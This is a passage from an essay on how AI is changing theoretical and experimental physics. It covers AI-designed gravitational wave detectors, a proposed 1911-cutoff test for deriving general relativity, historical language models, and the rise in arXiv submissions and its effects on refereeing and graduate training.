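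These objections are all mathematical, so physicists could settle them by reasoning, and could even check some of the disputed steps in Lean. Chandrasekaran has also left an important test for later: calculating how often two gravitons scatter off each other at right angles. Until somebody finishes the theory, it makes no definite prediction to compare with an experiment.

Even a finished version might not be the only one. Chandrasekaran writes that two quantum theories could each give finite answers and agree with general relativity at low energies, yet predict different probabilities for the same measurement. One reason is that the order of multiplication matters in quantum mechanics. For a particle with position x and momentum p, the expressions xp²x and (x²p² + p²x²)/2 are equal in classical physics but differ by ħ² in quantum mechanics. A physicist starting from the classical theory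 has to choose between such expressions, and in more complicated formulas the choice can change the predictions.

Chandrasekaran hopes that symmetry and the rules for joining regions will fix the probabilities. If they do not, the case would clearly illustrate Carena's premise that several consistent theories can fit the same data. Physicists would then have to measure the probabilities, but the effects are far too small for any existing instrument to detect. Daniel Harlow, who studies quantum gravity at MIT, told an interviewer that nobody can hand him a Lean certificate for the right theory, according to 虎嗅网.

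Weaker proposals are much more common. 虎嗅网 cites a German physicist's count that papers on unified theories on Zenodo, an open repository, increased more than 300-fold in two years. It also describes a Reddit user who found that a language model kept adding an adjustable number to his theories to make them fit the data. Such a fit is weak evidence, because the number can be adjusted to match conflicting results. If a theory gave the bending of starlight as kGM/(c²b) with k adjustable, then k = 4.5 would fit the best Sobral result, 3.7 the Príncipe result and 2.1 the blurred plates. Einstein's theory fixed k at 4 before the eclipse, so the measurement could have proved it wrong.

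### A detector designed by AI

AI can help produce new measurements by helping to design and run experiments. Leong (2026), in *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined*, recounts how the physicist Mario Krenn, one of the developers of AI-Mandel, first tried this. His team was stuck on the design of a quantum experiment, so he left an algorithm searching overnight. By the next day it had found a working arrangement that the team considered counterintuitive.

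*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) applied the idea to much larger instruments. Gravitational waves are ripples in spacetime from events such as the merger of two black holes. The American LIGO detectors split a laser beam, send the halves down two perpendicular arms 4 km long, and recombine them. A passing wave lengthens one arm and shortens the other, which changes how the two halves combine. The arms typically change by a few hundredths to a few tenths of a percent of a proton's width.

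Krenn and colleagues estimate that ten mirrors and beam splitters (partly transparent mirrors that divide a laser beam) allow more than 100 million layouts, each with many adjustable settings. For the largest grid of parts they used, Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* gives about 10³⁰ configurations. It estimates that people have explored around ten fundamentally different layouts in 60 years.

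Trying every layout is impossible, and improving a layout gradually is difficult because a mirror is either there or not. Krenn and colleagues avoided this problem by using a grid of cells, each with a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. A completely transparent mirror has the same effect as no mirror, so a program can remove one gradually by making it more transparent. Choosing a layout then means choosing numbers, up to 187 for a grid of three by three cells and 463 for five by five. For each number, the program can work out which small change would improve the detector.

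The program, Urania, searched for designs with the lowest noise relative to the signal over a chosen range of frequencies, without exceeding the laser power the parts could withstand. A simulator calculated each design's performance at 100 frequencies. When the physicists used fewer, Urania found useless designs that were sensitive only at the exact frequencies checked. It ran 1,000 searches at once, favoured the better designs when choosing where to search next, and removed parts that made no difference. The whole search took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or 170 years on a single processor.

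Urania is an optimisation program and not a language model, so its success is no evidence about what Astra or Claude could design.

### How good are the designs?

The physicists compared the designs with LIGO Voyager, a proposed successor to today's detectors. To make the comparison fair, they first optimised more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each range of frequencies. Any remaining advantage must therefore come from a better layout. Urania found more than 50 layouts that beat the optimised Voyager, and the largest improvements in sensitivity were:

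| Target | Frequencies | Largest improvement |
|---|---|---|
| General use | 20–5000 Hz | 4.2 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1000 Hz | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron star mergers | 800–3000 Hz | 5.3 times |

The improvement is smaller when averaged over the whole range, at 1.6 times for supernovae and 4.1 times for the aftermath of neutron star mergers. Still, a detector that is 4.1 times as sensitive can observe the same kind of event 4.1 times as far away. The volume of space it covers, and so the number of events, grows by a factor of 4.1³, or about 69.

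Most of the designs the physicists studied feed laser light into the arms from the far ends instead of splitting one beam at the corner. The general-purpose design uses two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager uses one 152-watt laser. The supernova design contains mirrors weighing only 10 grams, which move under the pressure of the light. Their motion makes the signal about a thousand times stronger but adds little noise.

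All these gains come from simulations, and Krenn and colleagues have not built a detector. The main comparison includes noise from the lasers and from quantum effects, but not from heat in the mirrors. When the physicists calculated the heat noise for the simplified designs, it was unacceptably high in those with short cavities between lightweight mirrors. To reduce it, they raised the minimum cavity length from 10 cm to 5 m. They also gave up half the sensitivity of the neutron star design to make it simpler, which would cut the gain in detected events from about 69 times to eight or nine. Keeping two lasers in step may be difficult with current technology, although a single split laser could replace them.

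The work appeared in Physical Review X in April 2025. Space.com's *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones* reports that a few of the designs could become upgrades to existing observatories if tests succeed. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) describes a neural network that imitates the slow simulator, which speeds up the search for further designs.

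Krenn and colleagues expect the method to work wherever there are many possible designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a clear measure of success. When these conditions are met, designing a detector is a well-posed problem, much like those in TheoPhysEval. But people still decided which signals were worth looking for. The simulator also relies on known physics, so it cannot show what a new detector would find.

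### AI in the laboratory

Language models have begun to run experiments too. In October, The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) described the work of Logan Wright at Yale, who builds experiments with fully machine-controlled inputs and outputs and lets an AI run them. In one, his team studies how the shape of a laser pulse affects a rubidium atom. Claude controls the pulses and collects the data, and the physicists can send it suggestions from their phones.

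Claude can reportedly do a week's worth of human work on an experiment in one night, but this is a newspaper's estimate, with no measurements from the experiment to support it. If a working week is 40 hours and a night is 12, Claude would be working about three times as fast as people, and the rest of the gain would come from working while they sleep. Claude is also limited to the equipment that Wright's team has connected to a computer, so it can try another pulse but cannot realign a mirror that has no motor or notice a smell of burning.

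In large experiments, the main problem is often finding a rare signal in enormous amounts of data. Bunches of protons cross in the LHC up to 40 million times a second, but each of the large detectors can permanently store data from only a few thousand of these crossings per second. Neural networks help physicists choose which ones to keep, and nobody can recover the rest. A network trained to recognise known particles may discard the first sign of an unknown one, so some physicists train networks to flag anything unusual instead. These networks can show where to look, but physicists still have to rule out a fault in the detector.

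### Which delays AI can shorten

The eight years between Einstein's first prediction in 1911 and the eclipse results include most of the delays that physicists still face. Einstein spent four of those years on the theory, and better reasoning could have shortened that work. A German expedition set out to test the 1911 prediction in Crimea in August 1914, but the First World War began and Russia interned the team. The Astronomer Royal, Frank Dyson, then realised that the eclipse of May 1919 would be unusually suitable because the Sun would be in front of the Hyades, a cluster of bright stars. An AI with a star catalogue could have found this alignment in seconds. It could also have measured the photographic plates much faster than the astronomers, who announced their results in November.

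But nobody could have made the eclipse happen sooner. It lasted about five minutes on Príncipe, where clouds spoiled most of the photographs. At Sobral, the astronomers had to wait until July to photograph the same stars without the Sun in the way.

Modern instruments take longer. Construction of LIGO began in 1994, and it first detected a gravitational wave in 2015. Even if design and analysis had taken a third of those 21 years and AI had done both instantly, 14 years would have remained, because workers would still have had to build the vacuum tubes, polish and hang the mirrors, and track down unexpected sources of noise in the finished machine.

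Random error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so a result ten times as precise needs a hundred times as much data. AI can extract more information from each observation, but only up to the amount the observation contains.

A better design can shorten the wait indirectly. If a detector would record a certain kind of event once in 69 years, one that covers 69 times the volume would record it about once a year. Help with design is probably the most valuable help AI can give with testing theories, but somebody still has to pay for the detector and build it. In quantum gravity the obstacle is larger, because physicists know of no affordable design that would reach the Planck energy. AI would first have to help them find an effect they can measure at lower energies.

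## Whether AI could find a new theory, and whether people would understand it

AI's results in physics so far follow from theories that people had already built, and a person supplied the basic approach in Chandrasekaran's proposal for quantum gravity. Jim Halverson, in his comparison with skyscrapers, expresses a larger hope that AI will help change how physicists understand nature. For that, AI would have to take a leading part in building a theory, which is the first step of discovery.

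### What would count as a new theory

A new consequence is something people could have derived from a theory they already had. The nine-loop amplitude is an example, since the theory fixed the answer long before Claude computed it. But nobody can derive a new law from the old theory. For example, correct reasoning from Newton's law of gravitation doesn't lead to Einstein's 1.75 arcseconds.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sorts discoveries into new solutions, new equations or laws, and new frameworks. A new framework brings a new principle or a new mathematical language, as general relativity did. The paper finds that AI has produced many new solutions and some new equations or laws, but no new frameworks. It counts new equations or laws generously, including language models' formulas for scattering amplitudes, even though the gluon formula follows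 from a theory that physicists have had for decades.

New concepts can also appear inside an old theory. The electrons Laughlin studied obeyed ordinary quantum mechanics, yet nobody had thought of a disturbance that carries a third of an electron's charge. AI could therefore change how physicists understand nature without finding a new fundamental law. This is a more modest version of Halverson's hope, and it is easier to test because experimenters can study a new state of matter in a laboratory but cannot reach the Planck energy.

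### Finding laws in data

Computers have been finding laws in measurements for decades. The usual method is symbolic regression, in which a program tries many formulas and keeps short ones that fit. Suppose the program receives each planet's distance from the Sun, a, in units of the Earth's distance, and the length of its year, T, in Earth years. Mars has a = 1.524 and T = 1.881, and Jupiter has a = 5.203 and T = 11.86. If the program tries T = aᵏ, k = 1.50 fits both planets. The program has then found T = a^(3/2), the law Johannes Kepler published in 1619.

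BBC Science Focus describes a Cornell University program that in 2009 learned Newton's second law and the conservation of momentum from data on a swinging pendulum. In 2018 an MIT program used the paths of a ball bouncing in several simulated worlds to work out the laws of each world, then combined some of those laws into more general ones. In 2020 another MIT program, AI Feynman, recovered all 100 equations that its developers had taken from Richard Feynman's physics lectures.

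People already knew the law in each of these cases. Shalyt and colleagues also mention that symbolic regression found a new formula for predicting the concentration of dark matter from the mass of nearby cosmic structures, but they call it only a candidate.

Symbolic regression also starts with a large advantage, because people have already chosen what to measure. A program given only distances and periods doesn't have to rule out a planet's colour. Newton explained Kepler's law with a force that weakens as 1/r², but tables of planetary positions don't list forces.

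Neural networks don't need a formula, so they may predict well without finding the underlying law. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues gave a model data from several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, hoping it would find the law of gravitation. According to China's Science and Technology Daily, the model produced a different law of gravity for each system, and all of them were wrong.

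For example, suppose a star has two planets in circular orbits at distances 1 and 4. In suitable units, the star's pull is 1 at the first distance and 1/16 at the second. The straight line 1.3125 − 0.3125r gives both values, so it fits this system perfectly. But at distance 2 the line gives 0.69 instead of 0.25, and beyond distance 4.2 it makes gravity repulsive. A different line would fit a system with planets at distances 2 and 3.

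### Can a language model invent a premise?

Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that Einstein had too little data for better pattern-finding to have led to general relativity. Zahavy points out that Newton's theory of gravity had only one known failure, the extra 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit. Mercury goes around the Sun about 415 times in a century, or some 540 million arcseconds, so the error was less than one part in ten million. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce.

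Such a system would also have found simpler fixes than curved space. Astronomers had proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to account for Mercury's motion. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested changing the exponent in Newton's law of gravity instead. If gravity weakens as 1/r^(2+δ), a nearly circular orbit turns by about πδ radians in each revolution. Mercury's extra shift is 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians per revolution, so δ is 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, and an exponent of 2.00000016 removes the error. Hall's law failed only when astronomers compared it with the Moon's motion.

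Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction draws conclusions from premises, induction generalises from many cases, and abduction invents an explanation for a surprising fact. He considers AI strong at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but thinks language models cannot perform abduction because of how they work. Einstein imagined how gravity and acceleration would feel and made their equivalence a premise of his theory. Zahavy thinks AI would need realistic simulations of the physical world to do something similar.

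Zahavy also concedes that a language model that started from Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity. It might even have avoided Einstein's worst mistake, which delayed him by about two years. In 1912 and 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly believed that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Zahavy lists seven requirements that Einstein wanted his theory to meet. There are only 2⁷ = 128 ways to keep or drop them, so a program could have examined every combination.

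Zahavy also grants that AI could notice a conflict between two accepted theories. This weakens his case, because such a conflict is a reason to look for a new theory even if the data contain no error. Einstein began with the conflict between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at any distance, and special relativity, in which no influence can travel faster than light. Zahavy shows convincingly that fitting data would not have been enough, but not that a language model could never propose the right premise.

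Results published since he wrote in January 2026 are also evidence against a strict limit. In May an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, using techniques from two different fields. Mullainathan called this a genuine conceptual advance because the model had introduced small new abstractions, though it built them from ideas already in the literature. Shalyt and colleagues think that AI is creative enough, and that the harder problem is judging which new idea is worth years of work. Scientists seldom write down how they exercise this kind of taste, so models have little to learn it from.

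### Hassabis's 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that researchers train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and test whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would regard success as a sign of artificial general intelligence, a system with all human cognitive abilities. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports that he chose such a hard test because he wants AI to come up with groundbreaking conjectures of its own, not just settle existing ones.

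The difficulty of the test depends heavily on the cutoff year. By the end of 1911, Einstein had published special relativity, the equivalence principle and his first prediction for the bending of starlight. A model trained on these papers would start with much of what Zahavy considers the creative leap. It would still have to come up with the idea of describing gravity as curved space and then find the equations. A cutoff in 1906, the year before Einstein thought of the equivalence principle, would make the test much harder.

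Researchers would then need enough old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest language model they know of that was trained on historical text. It has 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A 1911 cutoff would leave less text. Even GPT-5, which is far stronger than the original ChatGPT, failed nearly all of CritPt's problems in 2025. A model with a 1911 cutoff might therefore produce the right idea and still fail at the mathematics.

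The training text would also have to include the right works. Talkie learned mainly from English text, but Einstein published in German, and Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had presented in French much of the mathematics he needed.

Old pages are also hard for computers to read. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computing, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the old text, which would ruin the test.

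### Keeping out later knowledge

Modern facts also enter the training data in other ways. A library may list a new edition under the date of the original, or an old book may come with a recent introduction. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents containing phrases that revealed a later date, but talkie can still produce some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. If only one token in a million came from later text, talkie's training data would contain 260,000 such tokens, about as much as two books and more than enough for an account of general relativity.

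A model can also pick up modern ideas after its training on the old text, because developers usually train it further to answer questions well. Levine and colleagues used one Claude model to rate talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it, and they acknowledge that this influenced its behaviour. In a physics test, a modern judge that rewarded sensible answers could steer the model towards relativity without mentioning it.

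### What would earn a pass?

The examiners could compare the model's theory with measurements. The four theories below give different answers, in arcseconds.

| Theory | Mercury's extra shift per century | Bending of starlight at the Sun's edge |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's, with light as particles | 0 | 0.87 |
| Nordström's (1913) | −7 | 0 |
| Einstein and Grossmann's draft (1913) | 18 | 0.87 |
| General relativity (1915) | 43 | 1.75 |

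Only general relativity gets both right. But a model that produced the 1913 draft by itself would have done something remarkable, which a pass-or-fail score would not show.

The number of attempts a model gets matters even more. In a programming test, Levine and colleagues gave their historical models 100 tries at each problem and counted it as solved if any one of them worked. This is reasonable for programming, because a computer can run each program to check whether it works. If a model proposed 100 theories of gravity, a judge who already knew general relativity could pick out the right one, but nobody in 1911 could have. A fair test would make the model choose a single theory and defend it.

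### Attempts so far

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has come closest to trying the test. He meant to train his model, Machina Mirabilis, only on text from before 1900 and have it arrive at quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. It has 3.29 billion parameters, a quarter as many as talkie. The standard version was trained on some text written after 1900, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, so Hla also trained a version on cleaner data. *GPT-1905* describes a related model trained on about 40 billion tokens, which cover Max Planck's early work but not special relativity.

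Hla then trained the model to reason about observations that contradicted the physics it had learned, such as radioactive decay and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. An intermediate version scored 0.58 on his physics evaluation, according to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, and a later version scored higher. These scores are hard to interpret because they depend heavily on how the evaluation grades partly right answers.

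The model's answers were mostly wrong. Science and Technology Daily reports that it could produce plausible-sounding physics but usually just imitated old texts. Its best answer was that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea Einstein used to explain the photoelectric effect in 1905, but the model did not develop it further. For general relativity, Hla even supplied Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, which includes the equivalence of gravity and acceleration.

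These failures are weak evidence of what Astra or Claude could do, because historical models are still small and cheap. Constantin (2026), in *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, trained one with a 1900 cutoff for about $80. A larger model could fail for the same reasons, so researchers should first check that it can solve easier problems from the period, such as deriving the 1911 prediction from the equivalence principle. If it managed that but never arrived at curved space, researchers would learn much more from the failure.

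A clean success would be strong evidence that AI can build theories, but it would not guarantee a theory of quantum gravity. Einstein could test his equations against Mercury's orbit, but physicists have no equivalent measurement for quantum gravity. Shalyt and colleagues suggest a second kind of test, in which a program has to discover the hidden laws of artificial worlds. If AI passed both kinds of test but still found no comparable theory of the real world, the reason might be that the remaining laws of physics are too complicated or too hard to test.

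### Will physics soon follow mathematics?

The pace of recent progress gives some support to the expectation that physics will trail mathematics by only a few months. Kagan-Kans reports that around May 2026 a leading model failed the first unpublished problem that Suvrat Raju gave it. By September, in preliminary results, the leading models solved about 60% of the problems in his benchmark. Astra's first score, nearly 90%, came soon afterwards.

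All of this progress was in solving well-posed problems. Models can practise these on a large scale because a person or a program such as Lean can check the answers. Similarly, a program can play millions of games of Go against itself because the rules are fixed and every game has a winner. Physicists who doubt that AI can build theories object that nature's rules are not known in advance, and that it may take decades to find out whether a new theory is right.

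The objection is a good reason to doubt a forecast of months, but it does not rule out success, since Einstein had no rule book either. Artificial worlds could give AI some of the practice it lacks, because their designers know the hidden laws and can check the answers at once. It is uncertain whether the skill would carry over to nature, since such worlds contain only the kinds of law their designers thought to include.

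### Could people understand what AI finds?

A theory could be correct without anyone understanding it. Chang reports that some experts fear people will soon be unable to understand what computers prove, much as Newton would be lost if he encountered modern mathematics. Humphries (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, notes that experts do not yet understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although Lean can check it.

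But Newton could have learned modern mathematics, as students do every year, so the comparison suggests a delay more than a permanent barrier. People have come to understand AI results before. When Anthropic's Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, the construction was hard to understand at first. Shalyt and colleagues report that others have since explained it geometrically and generalised it. Physics World notes that designs by programs such as PyTheus have revealed physical mechanisms that researchers had not recognised.

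AI may also help with the explaining. Malone interviewed Nichol Furey, a mathematical physicist in Berlin, for *AI's black box problem*, a July 2026 feature in Physics World. Furey thinks physicists and mathematicians often write too opaquely and that AI systems take more account of their readers.

Malone's main subject is the black box, a system that gives accurate answers in a way nobody can follow. Particle physicists have relied on such systems for years. Machine learning helped them separate the rare signs of a Higgs particle from much more common events in the LHC. According to a review that Malone cites, they would otherwise have needed 15% to 125% more data for the same sensitivity. At a steady rate of collisions, two years of measurements would have become 2.3 to 4.5 years.

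Those physicists did not understand every connection in their networks, but they understood the theory, so they knew what a Higgs particle should look like and could test the networks on simulated collisions. In 2024, the ATLAS team at the LHC used a network to flag unusual collisions and found no significant deviation from the Standard Model. If they had found one, physicists would still have had to confirm it and find a theory to explain it.

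### A formula that nobody can explain

If AI produced a formula that correctly predicted new measurements, that would be a discovery even if nobody could explain why the formula worked. Physicists have often used a formula before they understood it. Planck's formula for the glow of hot objects is one of the most important examples.

In 1900 physicists had a formula by Wilhelm Wien that worked at high frequencies. In modern notation, it gives the average energy of something vibrating at frequency ν as hν e^(−hν/kT), where T is the temperature and h and k are constants. In October, Heinrich Rubens told Planck about new measurements at low frequencies, where the energy was simply proportional to the temperature. Planck looked for a formula that covered both cases and found

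U = hν/(e^(hν/kT) − 1).

When hν is much larger than kT, the 1 in e^(hν/kT) − 1 hardly matters, and Planck's formula is almost the same as Wien's. When hν is much smaller than kT, e^(hν/kT) − 1 is almost hν/kT, so U is almost kT. If hν is a tenth of kT, for example, Planck's formula gives 0.95kT but Wien's gives only 0.09kT.

Rubens found that the formula fitted his measurements, but Planck had no explanation for it. By December, Planck could derive it by assuming that the vibrating objects take up energy only in portions of size hν. At first he did not think he had learned much about nature from this. Einstein took the portions more seriously in 1905, and physicists did not have a full quantum theory to explain them until the 1920s. By then they had used the formula for a quarter of a century, and it had led them to much of the new theory.

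Planck's formula was easy to build on because it was short. It contained a new constant, h, which physicists could measure in other ways and soon found in the photoelectric effect and in atoms. A neural network trained on the same measurements might have predicted the glow just as well, but the information about h would have been spread over thousands of parameters, and nobody would have known to look for a constant.

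For this reason, Shalyt and colleagues worry that AI in science is moving away from explicit formulas. Early programs searched for them, but some of the most successful recent systems, such as AlphaFold for protein shapes and GraphCast for weather, predict accurately without producing any. They attribute the change to what people choose to reward.

David Sutherland, a theoretical physicist in Glasgow, told Malone that being able to reproduce a result matters more than being able to interpret the model behind it. Admir Greljo of the University of Basel thinks people could check even a fully autonomous AI scientist by repeating its calculations and testing its predictions. They are right about trust, because a prediction that keeps succeeding should be believed whether a person or an AI made it. But physicists can reproduce a result without knowing which assumption to change when a prediction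 fails, or where else the same idea might apply.

Some fields may have no short formula. Shalyt and colleagues point out that simple laws are common where physicists can study one scale at a time. A planet's orbit, for example, hardly depends on the atoms inside the planet. Many problems in chemistry and biology involve scales that nobody can separate, so an accurate black-box model may be the best anyone can get. In gravity and particle physics, physicists have found short laws so far, which is a reason to keep asking for them.

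Shalyt and colleagues also consider the possibility that AI systems will develop mathematics they can share with one another but cannot explain to people. Physicists could still test a theory of this kind if it predicted definite numbers. In 1919, astronomers could have measured the Sun's 1.75-arcsecond deflection of starlight on their photographic plates without understanding general relativity. But they would have had to rely on someone who understood the theory to tell them what to measure next, as physicists might have to rely on AI.

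## What cheap calculation does to papers, jobs and training

Physicists still choose the questions, judge the answers and train their successors. Easier calculation with AI is changing how much they publish, how they teach and how freely they talk to each other, which could speed up discovery or slow it down. Only the rise in the number of papers shows up in statistics for a whole field. The evidence on training, secrecy and access comes mostly from individual physicists describing their own experiences or expectations.

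### Counting papers

Physicists post most new papers on arXiv, a website for preprints, usually before a journal has refereed them. arXiv's section for high-energy theory includes string theory and much of quantum field theory. It received about 30% more papers from January to October 2026 than in the same months of 2025, according to 果壳's *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), a Chinese article based mainly on Kagan-Kans's interviews. In the previous twenty years, the largest yearly rise was 8%.

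Such figures are easy to get wrong. In February Woit (2026), in *Looks Like it is Happening…*, reported that submissions had nearly doubled. Woit is a mathematician at Columbia University and a longtime critic of string theory. He had used arXiv's default search, which dates each paper by its latest version, so a 2020 paper revised in December 2025 counted as a December 2025 paper. This makes the most recent months look unusually busy, because authors have not yet had time to revise those papers again. After a reader pointed out the problem, Woit recounted by the date of first submission:

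| Period | By latest version | By first submission |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 → December 2025 | 780 → 1,192 (+53%) | 815 → 855 (+5%) |
| January 2025 → January 2026 | 659 → 1,137 (+73%) | 544 → 617 (+13%) |
| First half of February 2025 → 2026 | 333 → 581 (+74%) | 276 → 311 (+13%) |

In *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications* (2026), Philip Chang had Claude Code repeat the search with the original dates and also found that most of the doubling disappeared.

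The January rise that remained, from 544 papers to 617, could have been luck. The difference was 73 papers, and chance alone typically makes two such counts differ by about √(544 + 617), or 34. By summer, luck was no longer a plausible explanation. Woit (2026), in *HEP-TH and AI*, counted about a third more papers over three months than in earlier years, and 49% more in August than in August 2025. Increases of 13% in January and 49% in August are consistent with an average of about 30% for the ten months.

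arXiv's own monthly lists support the claim that growth used to be slow. The list for high-energy theory, *High Energy Physics*, had 602 entries in October 2018, including papers that belong mainly to other sections. The October 2019 list had 648, the October 2021 list 629 and the October 2025 list 773. That is growth of 28% in seven years, about as much as 果壳 reports for 2026 alone. Four Octobers cannot rule out a single year above 8%, however.

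AI is the most likely cause of the rise, though the counts don't show what caused it. Woit argues that other influences, such as the growing number of scientists in China, would act more slowly. Only a few of the papers he looked at openly depended on AI-generated results, so nobody can tell from the papers how many of the extra ones AI made possible.

### Are more papers more knowledge?

The October 2025 list averages 25 papers a day. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken a physicist about four hours a day, and 30% more papers would raise that to almost five and a half. According to 果壳, Matthew Schwartz thinks many of the new papers are badly written but the science in them is probably fairly solid. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compares the situation to an endless buffet, where even excellent food is no use to someone who is already full.

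The extra papers may also be less interesting. Woit took what he describes as a quick look at the August papers and saw no sign that they were better, "rather the opposite", while mathematicians were getting striking results with the same tools. He has long had a low opinion of the field. Kevin Zhou, a particle physicist commenting on Woit's February post, said his journal club was struggling to find new papers worth discussing. But first submissions had risen by only about 13% by then, so AI may not have been the main reason.

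Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, expects many correct papers that nobody cares about. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), he says that being interesting may matter more than being correct in theoretical physics. Many breakthrough papers had flaws that others later fixed. If he is right, AI is making correctness easier to achieve, even though it is the less valuable quality.

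Some of the benefit may not show up in new papers. Chethan Krishnan, a theorist who commented on Woit's later post, used to drop ideas that led too far outside his specialty. He now drops fewer because AI helps him learn unfamiliar subjects. Emil Martinec, another theorist, had avoided numerical work because learning to do it well took too long, but he now does it with Claude. He jokes that in algebra "it makes mistakes an order of magnitude faster than I can", which still lets him explore more possibilities and concentrate on the best one. Martinec also expects a huge number of useless results. Physicists could therefore learn more as they publish more, but the number of papers won't measure how much more they learn.

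### Refereeing and moderation

Writing a paper has become faster, but somebody still has to check it. arXiv relies on volunteer moderators, who often only glance at the title and abstract if they know the author. Sigurðsson explains that the system worked because professional researchers risked their reputations with every paper they posted. That risk deters strangers less, because they have no reputation to lose. Zhou describes four papers that one group posted in a single month, all in different fields, with standard equations placed side by side but not connected.

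All of arXiv is under this pressure, not just physics. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, a month that also brought almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators. Submissions grew fastest in computer science. According to 闻乐 (2026), submissions to arXiv's AI section grew more than sixfold in two years, and arXiv complained that authors were slicing one piece of research into several "salami papers".

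arXiv responded with two rules. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors risk a year's suspension if a paper contains unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist. Since October 1, nobody may submit more than two papers a month, and rejected papers count towards the limit. arXiv calls the limit a stopgap.

October still set a record of 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October has one more day than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. One month of data is too little to judge the limit, and most theorists write far fewer than two papers a month. With only two submissions a month, authors may be less likely to split related results into several papers.

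Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the pace of science to the time volunteers have for moderating. That description is fair, but removing the limit wouldn't give the volunteers more time, and good papers would wait in the same queue as bad ones.

Journals face the same problem. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News* (2026) reports that between early 2025 and early 2026, submissions across all fields rose by 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 a quarter, and by 20% at those that had received more than 1,500. The smallest journals also tend to be the least selective, so their faster growth could reflect a surge in weak papers, but it could also be legitimate growth.

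Refereeing can also fail at an established journal. Physics Letters B published the paper whose main idea Steve Hsu credited to GPT-5. Woit reports in *Theoretical Physics Slop* that Jonathan Oppenheim later concluded the idea was wrong. Referees missed mistakes long before AI, so one case does not show that they now miss more.

AI could do some of the checking, as Astra did when it found the errors in the TheoPhysEval answer key. It would help less with Sigurðsson's correct but uninteresting papers, because rejecting those takes taste.

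### Students' first projects

Most of the TheoPhysEval problems are altered versions of published calculations. Chandra and colleagues explain that supervisors often give this kind of exercise to graduate students starting research. A student might receive a paper about a black string in five dimensions and have to find the Page time in four. The student has to learn the vocabulary, read the earlier papers, rebuild the equations and get a numerical program to work. By the end, the student has mastered a technique and may have an original result, sometimes enough for a short paper.

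Astra can now get such a result for a few dollars. Chandra and colleagues therefore write that supervisors should no longer set these problems for beginners, unless everyone understands that the purpose is to work through the problem rather than to get the answer.

Students can still learn from doing a calculation that an agent could do, just as they have always learned from textbook problems that thousands of people had solved before them. But a first original result also gave a student something to show when applying for jobs and gave the supervisor a reason to spend months teaching. If an agent can produce the result in an afternoon, supervisors who mainly want papers have less reason to take on a beginner.

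果壳 reports that Suvrat Raju has stopped accepting new PhD students for now because he is concerned about their future and first wants a clearer idea of what they would face. He does not say that AI has made students unnecessary. His pause is one professor's decision and is weak evidence about admissions elsewhere.

Some students have begun earning $80 to $100 an hour by writing problems for companies that sell training data to AI developers. This work helps train systems that may take over the calculations the students were learning to do. Andreas Karch considers the work good extra income but points out that it is not a career and does not include health insurance.

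### Does judgement come from calculating?

Karch worries more about how physicists learn to think. In his experience, someone who does enough routine problems eventually understands the concept behind them, and he does not see how young people could skip this stage. Raju came to physics through problem solving, after the International Physics Olympiad convinced people he had talent.

If Karch is right, AI could weaken the skill that people need to use it well. Martinec finds that Claude needs "a firm guiding hand because it has zero physical intuition". He makes it describe the task in its own words and agree on a plan, then checks its work at each stage. Zhou thinks good physicists can write good papers with AI because they supply good problems and frequent corrections, which untrained people cannot supply.

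Sarah Demers, who chairs the physics department at Yale, sees the same danger for beginners. In Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures*, she says that researchers need to know enough to notice when a model is "going off the rails". As a student she felt humiliated whenever she had to ask someone how something worked, but she learned a lot from the conversations that followed. Students who ask a chatbot instead avoid the humiliation, but they also miss the chance to learn from those conversations.

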